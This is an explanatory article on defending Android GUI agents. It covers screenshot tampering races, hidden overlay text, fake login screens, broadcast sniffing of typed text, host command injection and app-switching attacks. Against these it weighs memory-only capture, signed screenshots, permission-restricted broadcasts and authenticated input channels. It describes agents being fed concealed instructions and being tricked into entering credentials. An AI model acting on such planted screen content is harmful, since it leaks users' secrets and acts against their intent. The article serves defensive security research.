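# Defences for GUI agents: protected screenshots, authenticated input and cross-checks against accessibility data

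## How an agent sees and controls a screen, and where it can be attacked

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, as a person would. Given a task in ordinary language, such as looking up a train or sending a message, the agent takes a screenshot, chooses something to press, presses it and takes another screenshot. It needs only the screen an app already shows to people, so it can work with apps whose makers never planned for it.

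This conflicts with the way phones keep apps apart. Android runs each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading another app's data or operating another app's buttons. An agent does both, across every app on the phone. An app that misleads the agent or eavesdrops on it can therefore reach data and controls that Android would not let it access directly. Researchers have proposed, and in some cases built, ways to protect the screenshot, authenticate the input and compare the screenshot with other descriptions of the same screen. Which attacks each defence can catch depends on which step of the agent's operation the attacker interferes with.

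### One round of the loop

For many Android agents, the control program runs on a separate computer, the host, connected to the phone by cable or Wi-Fi. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied five such agents and described their shared workflow.

The user types a task on the host, and the control program requests a screenshot from the phone. The phone copies its frame buffer, the memory that holds the full rectangular image sent to the display. Because the glass has rounded corners and often a hole for the camera, the screenshot includes some pixels that no user can see.

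The host fetches the screenshot and, with some agents, a structured list of the buttons and text fields on the screen. It may draw numbered boxes around the elements a user could press. It then sends the screenshot, the task and a record of earlier actions to a vision-language model, which chooses the next action. The model returns a short, structured reply, such as "tap element 3" or an instruction to type certain text. The control program translates this into a device command and sends it to the phone, the screen changes, and the next round starts with a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete, an error stops it, or it reaches a set number of rounds.

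The model takes up most of the time between observation and action. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this delay at between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds on six open-source Android agents. The screen can change in that time, for example when a call comes in. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at the given coordinates when the tap arrives, and the agents in that study had no way to tie a tap to the intended app. Security writers call this kind of weakness TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". A plainer name is the check-to-use gap, the time between capturing information and acting on it, during which the information can change.

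### The Android machinery

The host and phone communicate through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool Google supplies to programmers for testing apps. *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, the official Android Developers guide, describes a client on the computer that sends commands, a background program on the phone that carries them out, and a server on the computer that manages the traffic between them. To use ADB over a cable, the phone's owner must switch on USB debugging in a menu hidden by default, then unlock the phone and accept the computer's cryptographic key. On recent versions of Android, connecting over Wi-Fi requires pairing the devices with a code.

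So the key stops a stranger's computer from simply connecting to the phone, but it does not control what other apps on the phone can do with the agent's data. ADB can stream a screenshot straight to the host, but it can also save it as a file for the host to collect, and if that file is in shared storage, another app may access it first. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the agents' developers rather than ADB, because a debugging tool has become the routine control channel for software that handles messages and payments.

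Some agents also enter text using broadcasts, which are Android messages that any app registered for them can receive unless they are restricted. Android Developers' *Broadcasts overview* therefore warns programmers not to put sensitive information in unrestricted broadcasts. Apps written for Android 8 or later must already be running to receive most of these messages, but an app can meet this condition by staying active in the background.

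An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another, such as a floating chat bubble. An app can make its overlay nearly transparent and let touches pass through it, so the user keeps working without noticing it while the screenshot records its contents.

Accessibility data is the structured description of on-screen elements (text, role, position) that apps supply for screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind users. Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* presents it as a tree of buttons, lists and pieces of text, so it is also called the accessibility tree. An app that the user has enabled as an accessibility service can read the tree and is notified when a window opens or text changes. Elements in the tree may hold outdated information because a window's content can change at any time, according to Android Developers' reference documentation.

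Three app permissions matter here: drawing over other apps, acting as an accessibility service, and writing to shared storage. The user has to grant each one, but ordinary utility apps ask for them too. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can obtain such a permission by deceiving the user or simply getting their consent.

### Differences between agents

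Zhang and colleagues sort agents by whether they read pixels, structure, or both. They class four of their five agents as pixel readers, while the fifth, MobA, combines the screenshot with a layout description. MobileRun and Mobile-Use, the two agents tested in *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026), instead rely mainly on accessibility data and use screenshots as a supplement. Structured text of this kind takes less computation to process than an image and identifies buttons more reliably.

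Papers differ on how to classify AppAgent, one of the best-known frameworks. Zhang and colleagues list it as working from screenshots. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, list it as using a screenshot together with an XML file of the screen's elements, and Wu and colleagues also record both. This matters for defence because a consistency check, which compares two descriptions of the same screen, adds less work for an agent that already fetches two.

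Agents also differ in where they run and what access they have to the phone. Wu and colleagues distinguish three types. Manufacturers build some agents, such as Honor's YOYO, into the phone and give them privileged system access, including the ability to generate touches at a low level. Others are ordinary apps with ordinary permissions that work through the accessibility service. The rest are frameworks that drive the phone from a PC over ADB, and these are what Zhang and colleagues mean by "third-party agents". A manufacturer can change the operating system to suit its agent, but a framework's developer can change only the program on the host and how it uses Android's tools.

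Built-in agents are vulnerable too. Wu and colleagues tested nine agents from all three types, and every one failed against both transparent overlays and pop-ups that appeared just before a tap.

Browser and desktop agents run the same loop in different environments. A browser agent usually works in a browser that its own control program operates, and it can read the page's code as well as its appearance. The likely attacker is the page's author, who needs no program on the user's machine. A desktop agent typically captures a screen on which many programs have windows. Desktop programs running under one user account can commonly read the same files, and the operating system often separates them less strictly than Android separates apps. Files and input in transit are therefore a concern on desktops too, even where the particular Android attacks do not work. Yang and colleagues argue that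 attacks designed for web agents hardly transfer to mobile agents because the two differ so much in features, implementation and use. The reverse is probably also true, so results from Android should be applied elsewhere with some caution.

### Three places to attack

A system's attack surface is the set of channels through which an attacker can reach it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI agents and security and found that most attacks on agents target the stages where the agent reasons and selects an action. On a phone, the agent's attack surface consists of the channels that bring information in and carry commands out.

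An attacker can tamper with the content an app displays, for example by adding text too faint for a person to read or a false login page. The agent's screenshot then accurately records misleading content.

An attacker can also alter the screenshot while it is being sent from the phone to the host. The host then receives a false image, even though the attacker has not changed what the phone's screen shows.

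An attacker can also target the command on its way from the model's reply to the app that receives the text or tap. This route includes the control program that assembles the command on the host, the channel that carries it, and the text field where it ends up. Passwords can leak along the route without any visible change to the phone, and a badly assembled command can do damage on the host.

Zhang and colleagues use two headings, screen perception and misused channels. Splitting the channels by direction makes it easier to see what a given defence leaves open. A protected route for screenshots still delivers a deceptive screen intact, and it doesn't protect a password on its way back to the phone. An attack can also exploit timing without tampering with either channel. In the attack that Qian and colleagues built, a malicious app switches to a different app while the model is still working.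 The screenshot was accurate when the agent took it and the command arrives unaltered, but the command goes to the wrong app.

### What the attacker can do

Studies of these attacks mostly share a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and what remains trustworthy. They assume that a malicious app is already on the phone and that the agent is in the middle of a task. The phone is not rooted, meaning nobody has gained the full administrator control that Android normally withholds, and the attacker cannot modify Android, the agent or its model. For agents driven from a host, USB or wireless debugging must also be on.

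Within that outline, assumptions about the attacker vary a good deal, so a claim that a defence works has to be read against the attacker its designers assumed. Qian and colleagues give their malicious app no dangerous permissions (Android's term for those guarding sensitive data and functions, such as text messages and contacts), but they let the attacker practise beforehand on a similar phone to learn the agent's timing and the position of buttons. Zhang and colleagues allow anything from no permissions to an enabled accessibility service. *MobileProbe* (2026) assumes a more limited attacker, an ordinary app developer or content publisher who cannot intercept communications at the operating-system level. Under that model there is little reason to protect the channels, and deceptive content is the only remaining threat. The attacker in Deivasigamani and colleagues' work may not need a malicious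 app, because an instruction in a web page or calendar entry can reach the agent through the accessibility data.

### The July 2026 study

Zhang and colleagues' July 2026 study is the fullest test so far of the channels between phone and host. It covers five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The researchers wrote a single Android app of about 2,500 lines that carries out seven attacks, and ran it on two unrooted phones, a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15. The host was a Windows laptop. They planned 20 trials of each attack on each agent, and used the source code to explain why some attacks could not work against some frameworks.

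Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all seven. In a separate demonstration against AppAgent, the researchers combined several attacks and ran a command on the host PC from an app confined to the phone.

| Attack | Place | Permission the malicious app needs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-invisible text in an overlay | Content displayed | Draw over other apps |
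| Text under the rounded corners or camera cutout | Content displayed | Draw over other apps |
| Fake login screen | Content displayed | Accessibility service |
| Alteration of the saved screenshot | Image in transit | Write to shared storage |
| Interception of text sent by broadcast | Command in transit | None |
| Reading of entered text through accessibility events | Command in transit | Accessibility service |
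| Injection of a command on the host | Command in transit | Depends on how the attacker's text reaches the model |

The Hacker News, a security news site, pointed out that Wu and colleagues had injected instructions through overlays a year earlier, and that the newer paper does not cite them. The newer paper adds the rest of the attack chain, from the screen through the screenshot file to the host.

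"Open to" an attack also means different things in different rows of the table. For text in an overlay, a trial succeeded if the model could read out a harmless placeholder sentence. For the fake login screen, the agent had to try to enter credentials, and for command injection, a calculator had to open on the host. The overlay trials therefore show that hidden text reaches the model, but not that the model would obey it, and the researchers left writing persuasive instructions out of their scope.

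With only twenty trials, even twenty successes are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of about 86 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say they were testing whether such attacks were feasible, not how often they would succeed in ordinary use. They also had to replace the discontinued GPT-4V with GPT-4o, and GUI-Owl, which no hosted service offered, with Qwen3-VL. These changes could well alter the results for deceptive screens, but should matter much less where another app reads the text as it goes past.

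The researchers ran all their tests in a laboratory, on their own phones and accounts. Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using these techniques outside a controlled setting. He also said that the maintainers of the affected projects had not replied to private reports. The Hacker News checked the code on 17 July 2026 and found the vulnerable parts still in place. The study did not cover iPhones or the assistants that manufacturers build into their phones.

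### Where trust could sit

All five frameworks assume that the screenshot shows the phone's screen accurately and that the command line to the phone is private. Researchers have suggested four alternatives to relying on these assumptions, often more than one in the same paper. The agent's developers can secure the channels so that no other app can alter a screenshot or read what the agent types. Software can check the screenshot for hidden or altered content before the model acts on it. The operating system could certify what is on the screen and where input comes from. Zhang and colleagues think trust belongs there, but they add that Android does not yet offer an interface for this. Finally, designers can assume that any screen may be false and limit what the agent may do in response to it.

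## Keeping screenshots in memory, out of other apps' reach

The screenshot channel is easier to secure than any other channel between phone and host. Zhang and colleagues' tampering attack works only because the agent saves each screenshot in a file that other apps can reach. If the agent never creates the file, the attack fails, regardless of what the attacker wanted to add to the screenshot or which model the agent uses.

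Memory-only capture passes the screenshot straight to the agent without writing it to a file that other apps can reach. It involves no guessing and raises no false alarms. By contrast, a filter for hidden text relies on guesses about what counts as suspicious, and a model trained to resist false instructions may still follow some of them.

### Two commands or one

AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM all fetch a screenshot with two ADB commands. The first, for example `adb shell screencap -p /sdcard/screenshot.png`, captures the phone's screen and saves the image as a PNG in shared storage. The control program then runs `adb pull /sdcard/screenshot.png` to copy the file to the host. Between the two commands, any app with permission to write to shared storage can change the image.

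MobA streams each screenshot to the host with a single command, `adb exec-out screencap -p`. Because the command gives no file name, `screencap` outputs the image instead of saving it, and `exec-out` passes that output to the host. The host may save the image on its own disk, but no copy appears in the phone's shared storage.

The two-command version is common in software testing. For example, *adb utils*, a script in the repository for Google's R8 compiler, saves each screenshot to one fixed path in shared storage and then pulls it. This is harmless on a test phone with no hostile apps, but an agent that does the same on someone's personal phone may expose its screenshots to a hostile app.

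### Winning the race for the file

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the capture command returning and the pull command starting in 100 consecutive trials. It ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. Their malicious app checked for a new file every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so it could check 21 to 42 times during an average gap.

Agents vary widely around the average. Mobile-Agent-v3 deliberately sleeps for half a second between the commands, which leaves time for 50 to 100 looks. AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM run the commands back to back, but host scheduling, ADB and the phone's storage still add 50 to 100 milliseconds, enough for 5 to 20 looks.

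After noticing the file, the app must read the image, alter it and write it back before the host collects it. The researchers do not report how long this takes, but the app was evidently fast enough, since tampering succeeded in 19 of 20 trials against AppAgent and in all 20 against each of the other three agents that save files. As in the overlay trials, success meant only that the model could read a harmless sentence added to the screenshot, or recognise an app icon hidden in the colours of a blank image.

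Predictable file names help an attacker. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM reuse one name at every step, which appears in their public source code, so a malicious app can monitor a single path. AppAgent and AppAgentX number their files by step. An app that detects the file for one step can predict the name of the next and, according to the researchers, put a false image there in advance. The agent's own capture would normally overwrite that image, so the main benefit to the attacker is probably knowing the file's path in advance.

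Random file names would offer limited protection, because Android can notify an app when a file appears in a folder it can access, and the app can then read the name. The Hacker News found that AppAgentX already includes a timestamp in its file names, and the attack still worked every time.

Shortening the gap between the capture and the pull is not enough either. The half-second sleep in Mobile-Agent-v3 would be easy to delete, but AppAgent has no such sleep and still failed in 19 of 20 trials. Zhang and colleagues also claim to have widened AppAgent's gap with a hidden message that asked the agent to wait three seconds before its next capture. This is hard to reconcile with AppAgent's code, which runs the capture and the pull in succession without consulting the model in between. A wait chosen by the model should therefore delay both commands and leave the gap unchanged.

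The paper reports no tampering result for MobA, which streams its screenshots and so leaves no file to tamper with. The text describes MobA as immune, while the summary table lists "reduced feasibility" on the ground that streaming narrows the gap. "Immune" seems right for this attack, but the paper does not test whether an app could interfere with the stream in some other way.

### Does streaming slow the agent down?

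The most detailed timings come from the developer of Handsets, a command-line tool for controlling Android devices, who has an interest in showing that the standard commands are slow. Handsets' *Why adb screencap is slow* gives median times from an Android 15 emulator with a 1440 by 3120 pixel screen. The developer timed each complete method 20 times after three warm-up runs.

| Method | Uses a file on the phone? | Median time |
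|---|---|---|
| Save as PNG, then pull | Yes | 624 + 25 ms |
| Stream as PNG | No | 2,122 ms |
| Save uncompressed, then pull | Yes | 75 + 60 ms |
| Stream uncompressed | No | 675 ms |
| Handsets' in-memory copy, full-size JPEG | No | 24 ms |
| Handsets' in-memory copy, reduced JPEG | No | 12 ms |

On this emulator, Android's standard streaming command was slower than using a file. The comparison is rough because the times for the file methods are sums of separately measured steps and may omit some overhead. The time to stream a PNG also varied widely, from about 0.7 seconds at the tenth percentile to 3 seconds at the ninetieth. On physical phones, the developer says streaming a PNG takes 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, which is close to the time needed to save and pull one.

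PNG compression takes about 550 of the 624 milliseconds in the first row of the table, so the connection is not the bottleneck. The Android Open Source Project's *ADB Internals* reports a benchmark on a Pixel 8 connected by USB, with median speeds of 37 MiB per second for data streamed from the phone and 35 for pulled files. At those speeds, a 2 MB screenshot transfers in about 55 milliseconds either way.

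Handsets avoids that delay by keeping a copy of the display in memory and sending it as a JPEG, which is quicker to produce but loses some detail. HeadSpin's *Speeding Up Android Screenshots with MJPEG Servers* describes a smaller gain from a similar idea. Streaming JPEG images continuously cut the average time per screenshot from about 350 to 150 milliseconds. MaaFramework, however, automates apps by recognising images on the screen, and its documentation, *2.4 Control Methods*, advises against two JPEG-based methods because compression makes those images harder to match.

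MaaFramework rates streaming a PNG directly as just as slow and just as compatible as saving it to a file and pulling that file. By default it tries several methods, including the file-based one, and uses the fastest on the device. This is sensible for automation in general, but an agent's developer who wants memory-only capture would have to remove the file-based method from the list.

Speed is a poor reason to keep the screenshot file, because even a few hundred extra milliseconds would be a modest share of an agent's step. In a run of the desktop agent *UI-Mate* (2026), the median step took 3,030 milliseconds, of which the call to the model took 2,108. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), one existing desktop set-up took roughly 260 to 350 milliseconds to capture each screenshot and a little over 200 to transfer it, but it also waited for a fixed 2,100 milliseconds at every step. An optimised version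 captured the screen in about one millisecond.

### Safer files, other capture interfaces and repeated screenshots

An agent that must save screenshots to a file could use a folder that other apps cannot write to. This blocks the simple version of the race, but the screenshots' safety then depends on the programs that can access the folder. *Analyzing Use of High Privileges on Android* (2018) describes a screenshot app that relied on a background helper process with ADB's privileges, which took requests through a local network connection. A second app imitated the first one's messages, got the helper to take a screenshot, and copied the image out of the first app's data folder. The private folder did not help because the helper served any app that sent the right messages.

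Fast in-memory capture needs the same caution. Handsets leaves a process running on the phone with the privileges of the debugging account. Any design like this needs to check who is asking for a screenshot, or other apps could request screenshots from the process instead of reading them from a file.

ADB also has a framebuffer command, which returns the screen image directly. The documentation for Tango, a programming library for ADB, presents it as equivalent to streaming with `exec-out`. When an app has marked its window as secure, as banking and video apps often do, the framebuffer command fails and `screencap` produces a black image, so neither method gives an agent access to these screens. Users may welcome this, but an agent working from screenshots cannot operate those apps.

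As another option for agents that keep using files, Zhang and colleagues suggest taking several screenshots in rapid succession and checking that they agree. They did not test this, and it looks weak because an app that can alter one file can make the same change to the others, so the altered copies will still agree. Each extra PNG also adds more than half a second on hardware like the emulator above.

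Moving screens cause the opposite problem. The desktop defence in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) compares two captures and cancels the agent's action if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels have changed noticeably. On an idle Ubuntu desktop, less than 0.05 per cent of the pixels changed per second. On a Pixel 4's 1080 by 2280 pixel screen, the limit would be about 4,900 pixels, equivalent to a square roughly 70 pixels wide. A video or an animated advertisement could easily exceed that.

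A higher limit would let more tampering through, and even the strict limit would miss some. The desktop defence compares only brightness and ignores differences of 20 levels or less on a scale of 255. One of Zhang and colleagues' tampering methods changes colour but preserves brightness, so this comparison should miss it. Comparing every pixel exactly would catch the change, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the on-screen clock changed.

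### What a signed screenshot would need

With a digital signature, the host could detect tampering wherever the image had been on its way. The phone would hold a secret key *k*, and the host would hold the matching public key. For each screenshot the host would send a fresh random number *r*. The phone would capture an image *I*, note the time *t*, and return both with the signature

*s* = Sign(*k*, H(*I*) ‖ *r* ‖ *t*)

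Here H(*I*) is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any pixel changes, and ‖ means the values are joined. The host would recompute the fingerprint from the image it received and check the signature with the public key. It would also confirm that *r* was the number it had just sent, which prevents an attacker from passing off an old screenshot that the phone had signed. The timestamp lets the host reject an image that arrives late, and lets anyone who later examines the record see when the phone took it, if the phone's clock is right.

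Signing protects a screenshot only if the signer receives the pixels directly from the part of the operating system that assembles the display. If a program read the image from shared storage before signing it, a tampered picture would still get a valid signature. Other apps must also be unable to use the signing key.

Parts of such a system exist in designs for other purposes. *Securing Smartphones* (2014) proposes a small trusted component that keeps the user's key away from ordinary apps. The user presses a special key to enter a secure mode, reads a document there and approves the signature. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between AI agents, the kernel holds the agent's private key and signs entries in a record of the agent's actions, so the agent's code cannot forge them. Neither design signs screenshots, and there appears to be no published implementation of signed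 screenshots for GUI agents. Zhang and colleagues recommend cryptographically verified channels but did not build one.

The most similar system is probably *vWitness* (2020), which certifies what a person saw and did on a web page. Its designers rejected using screenshots of the completed form because an attacker could show the user one page and swap in another just before each capture, even at 30 captures a second. They also objected to sending pictures of a user's activity to a remote server.

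The swapping problem is less serious for an agent, because the signed image is the one the model reads. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the screen is still the same when the agent taps a few seconds later.

A signature also may not add much to streaming. If, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the attacker cannot modify Android or the agent, a streamed screenshot is already out of the malicious app's reach. Signatures are more useful when a screenshot passes through another company's server, or when somebody needs to show later what an agent saw. In either case the recipient needs the original image, because drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot or shrinking it would invalidate the signature.

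### Copies in logs and in the cloud

Memory-only capture protects a screenshot while it leaves the phone, but the host can still save a copy. AppAgent and AppAgentX store screenshots in local logs so that users can replay a task. *UI-Mate* saves the screenshots, model inputs and actions from every run in a form that users can export as training data. On a desktop, the attacker's program may have access to the same files as the agent, so it could also tamper with a saved copy. Qian and colleagues note that earlier research identified this risk for desktop agents.

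When the model runs in the cloud, its provider receives the screenshots too. Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *PriMobiBench* that providers may by default keep such data in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and may keep some stored conversations longer. They examined what a provider, or anyone else with access to those logs, could learn from them without interfering with the agent.

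The researchers invented 50 user profiles and placed 2,960 pieces of private information in screenshots from 16 Android apps. A typical task produced about 11 screenshots containing seven to ten private details. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the five models tested, identified 74.7 per cent of the details in the main experiment. The paper's abstract gives 82.5 per cent, which matches the result without defences in a later experiment, but the researchers do not explain the difference. When the same model built a profile of the user from a whole task, it got up to 71.2 per cent of the attributes right. With one style of prompt, it recovered 83.3 per cent of the attributes that appeared explicitly, such as names and phone numbers, and 59.1 per cent of those it had to infer, such as interests or occupation.

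The profiles were fictional, and image-generation software added about a third of the private details. The results therefore show what a model can extract from such screenshots, but not whether any provider does this.

Cen and colleagues also tested a defence in which a smaller model on the user's own machine blurs private parts of the screen before the screenshot goes to the cloud. When the filter left whatever the task required visible, GPT-5-mini's success at building profiles fell from 69.5 to 47.2 per cent, and the agents' rate of choosing the expected action fell by 6 to 10 per cent relative to its original level. Blurring all private elements gave more privacy but reduced that rate by 15 to 20 per cent. The abstract reports a reduction in profiling of up to 58 per cent and a performance loss of about 8 per cent, but the first figure comes from the stricter filter, tested on the weakest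 model, and the second from the more lenient one.

The filter is also far too slow for everyday use. It averaged 19.7 seconds per screenshot on a high-end graphics card, which adds almost four minutes to a typical task in the study. And it cannot hide private information that the agent needs to do its job.

Running the main model on the phone avoids sending screenshots to the cloud. The agent in *Tandem* (2026) uses a four-billion-parameter model that runs on the phone's processor. It works from a text description of the controls, taken from the accessibility data, and attaches a screenshot only when that data is sparse. This leaves fewer images to protect, but the agent then relies on the accessibility data being accurate.

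None of these measures makes the contents of the screen trustworthy. MobA had no screenshot file to attack, but all three attacks on displayed content that Zhang and colleagues tried still worked against it. It tried to enter the user's credentials into the fake login page in all 20 trials. Streaming would also deliver, unaltered, a message in which a real person had written instructions for the agent.

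## Authenticating the text and commands an agent sends

The text an agent types travels from the host to a field on the phone. Another app may read that text or type in the agent's place. The remedies that Zhang and colleagues propose for text input address reading. Typing by another app needs separate protection, and a setting that prevents one of these attacks often doesn't prevent the other.

### A keyboard that accepts text from any app

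Android's built-in `input` command enters text by simulating key presses, but it cannot produce Chinese characters, accented letters or emoji. Software testers can get round this with ADB Keyboard (ADBKeyBoard's *Android Virtual Keyboard Input via ADB*), a keyboard app that receives text in a broadcast and enters it in the active field.

Any other app registered for the same broadcast gets a copy of the text, and nothing appears on the screen. Zhang and colleagues describe an app that registers through its manifest, the file Android reads at installation. Android 8 introduced limits on this, so for the attack to work, the app probably has to register while it is running.

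Open-AutoGLM encodes its text in Base64 before broadcasting it. Base64 represents data with letters, digits and a few symbols so that it passes through the command line unchanged. For example, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Anyone can decode it because Base64 uses no key.

Open-AutoGLM sends everything it types this way. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use `input` for plain text and fall back on the broadcast for other characters. The Hacker News found that MobA tests the whole string at once, so a single accented letter or emoji sends all of it over the open broadcast, while Mobile-Agent-v3 decides character by character. To type "café1234", MobA would broadcast all eight characters and Mobile-Agent-v3 only the "é".

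In the tests, each agent had to create a calendar event containing a name in non-English characters and an account number. The malicious app captured the sensitive text in all 20 trials against each of Open-AutoGLM, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3. Mobile-Agent-v3 probably leaked less than the other two despite the equal scores, because it sends digits through `input`, so the app should have received only the name.

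AppAgent and AppAgentX were immune because they use only `input`. The price is that they cannot type most of the world's languages.

Forged input is a separate danger, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. According to its instructions, ADBKeyBoard accepts broadcasts from other apps to enter text, press keys, clear a field or trigger actions such as "go". While the keyboard is active, a malicious app should therefore be able to clear an account number that the agent has just entered and type a different one.

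Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions does not stop another app from reading the text an agent types. The Hacker News notes that the agent is typing what the user asked for, so there is no suspicious action to confirm.

### Permission to read and permission to type

The simplest way to stop other apps from reading the broadcast is to address it to one app. If the sender names a package, the unique identifier of an installed app, Android delivers the message only to that package, according to Android Developers. Zhang and colleagues suggest naming the exact component instead, which works if the keyboard's manifest lists the receiver. If the keyboard registers the receiver while running, the sender must use the package name. Once the real keyboard is installed, a malicious app signed with another key cannot take over its package name.

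An address does not restrict the sender, however. Another app can address its own text to the keyboard just as easily.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a signature-level permission, which Android grants only to apps signed with the same key as the app that defines it. According to Android Developers' *Restrict interactions with other apps*, a permission named when sending a broadcast limits which apps can receive it, and a permission set on the receiver limits which apps can send to it. If a developer uses both, Android delivers the broadcast only when both checks pass.

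The host can limit which apps receive a broadcast with the `--receiver-permission` option of Android's broadcast command. The option appears in the help text in e Foundation's copy of the Android source code. The keyboard would define and hold a signature-level permission, and the host would require every receiver to hold it. The ADB shell, which runs the host's commands on the phone, can require the permission without holding it.

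The same permission does not work in the other direction. If the keyboard requires senders to hold its own signature permission, it blocks the agent as well as the attacker, because the agent's text comes from the ADB shell. The Android Open Source Project's build file specifies that the shell package is signed with the platform certificate, which belongs to whoever built the phone's system software. An agent's developer normally has no access to the key for that certificate.

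tynn, a programmer who raised the problem on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in 2016, found that such a set-up worked on an emulator and failed on a real phone. The likely explanation is that emulators often run the shell as root, and a root shell can send any protected broadcast. The failure is also easy to misread. Android checks the permission only when it tries to deliver the message, so the sender sees no error and the text simply never appears.

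tynn's solution was to require a system permission that the shell already holds and ordinary apps cannot obtain. Google uses the same approach. Android Developers' *ProfileInstallReceiver* describes a receiver intended only for developers' tools, which Google guards with Android's "dump" permission. There is no shortage of candidates: Bayton's *com.android.shell*, an entry in a catalogue of system apps, counts 627 permissions in the largest version of the shell package it has observed, 413 of them at signature or system level. Manufacturers ship their own versions, so a developer should pick a permission that all of them hold.

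| Measure | Stops other apps reading? | Stops other apps typing? | Accepts text from the ADB shell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address the broadcast to the keyboard | Yes | No | Yes |
| Require receivers to hold the keyboard's signature permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Require senders to hold the keyboard's signature permission | No | Yes | Not on an ordinary phone |
| Require senders to hold a system permission that the shell has | No | Yes | Yes |

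Zhang and colleagues did not test any of these settings on an agent, so the table is based on Android's documentation and tynn's experience. On that evidence, a developer could deal with both problems by addressing the broadcast to the keyboard and having the keyboard accept text only from senders with the "dump" permission. Both changes are small, though the second requires a modified version of ADB Keyboard.

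Signature permissions also have pitfalls. According to Android Developers, if a developer misspells a permission's name, a malicious app can define and acquire the misspelled permission. In *Custom Permissions*, mmurphy (2019) stresses that the scheme also depends on keeping the signing key secret. ADBKeyBoard's instructions tell users to install a debug build, which Android's tools sign with an automatically generated key. A developer whose agent relies on a signature should sign the keyboard with a properly guarded key.

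### Encrypting and authenticating each message

Zhang and colleagues recommend cryptographically verified channels but do not specify a protocol for them. Standard components would be enough to build such a channel between the host and a modified keyboard.

At the start of each session the two sides agree on a fresh secret, the session key, and derive from it an encryption key *E* and an authentication key *A*. The host numbers its messages 1, 2, 3 and so on. For message number *n* with text *m*, it computes

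*c* = Encrypt(*E*, *n*, *m*)

*a* = MAC(*A*, *n* ‖ *c*)

and sends *n*, *c* and *a*. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can compute, and ‖ again means the values are joined. The keyboard recomputes *a* from the number and encrypted text it received. If the two codes match and *n* is higher than the last number it accepted, it decrypts the text and enters it.

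The authentication code stops forgery. With a 128-bit code, a malicious app that guesses has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of success per attempt. The code does not hide the text, so the channel also uses encryption to keep passwords secret.

The counter prevents replay. Without it, an app could record the encrypted message that enters a zero and send it again, turning a payment of 100 into one of 1,000 without learning the key. The keyboard can also detect a missing message from a gap in the numbers. Because each session has a new key, recordings from an earlier session fail the check even though the numbering starts again.

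Encryption does not hide how many messages the host sends, when it sends them or roughly how long they are. An agent that sends one character at a time would reveal the length of a password, so the host should send whole strings and pad them to a standard length.

The host could also include the name of the intended app in the authenticated data. Android gives the keyboard the name of the app that owns the active field, so the keyboard could block text meant for a banking app if a different app had come to the front. This would help against the app-switching attack that Qian and colleagues built, but only for text, because taps don't pass through the keyboard.

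On the phone, the keyboard could keep its long-term private key in Android Keystore, a system service that lets an app use a key without exposing it to other apps. It could hold the session key in its own memory. On the host, the control program would keep its copy of the session key in memory rather than in a file that other programs under the same user account could read.

Setting up the first connection is harder. If the keyboard broadcast its public key to the host's side, a malicious app could try to substitute its own key and receive the session key instead. The user could compare a short code on both screens, but an overlay on the phone might fake the code, so the keyboard would have to block overlays while showing it. Storing a shared secret in the keyboard's installation file would not be safe either, because other apps can usually read that file.

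If Android correctly enforces the permissions in the table, a malicious app on the phone cannot read or forge the text, so encryption adds little protection against it. Encryption helps more when messages pass through a remote server or over ADB's older network mode, which does not encrypt its traffic. It also hides passwords on the host computer, where a command containing one in plain text may be briefly visible in the list of running processes.

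### Verified input events

Android can already authenticate some input. Android Developers' *Class android.hardware.input.InputManager* (2020) lists `verifyInputEvent` as new in API level 30 (Android 11). An app that receives a key press or touch can call this function to check whether the event came from the input dispatcher, the part of Android that routes input to windows.

Each event carries a 32-byte authentication code. OmniROM's *Add verifyInputEvent api to InputDispatcher*, a copy of the original change in a community-built version of Android, shows what the function can verify. It can verify details of a key press, including the key, time, source and any modifier keys such as Ctrl. For a touch, the details include the position of the first finger and whether another window was covering the one that received the touch. Android Developers' *VerifiedInputEvent* says programmers should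 treat these verified details as trusted.

This system does not cover text from ADB Keyboard, because a keyboard normally sends an app a string of characters rather than a series of key presses. Text and taps sent with `input` become key and touch events. An ordinary app cannot forge these events, since the dispatcher accepts injected events only from root or a program with the right permission. The ADB shell has that permission, and the events it injects go through the same dispatcher, so they probably pass verification. A bank's app could then confirm that a tap came through Android, but it could not tell whether the tap came from a finger, an agent or some other program that controls the ADB connection.

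A failed check is also inconclusive as evidence of forgery, because verification can fail during normal operation, according to OmniROM's copy of the function's documentation. Android itself uses the function cautiously. In the source code published by AICP, another community version, the system drops a key press on its way to a keyboard only if the event is at least 100 milliseconds old and fails verification. This rule applies only when a system setting is on, and only to combinations with keys such as Ctrl or Alt and to keys for which the keyboard has requested verification. A comment in the code lists events from accessibility services as work still to do.

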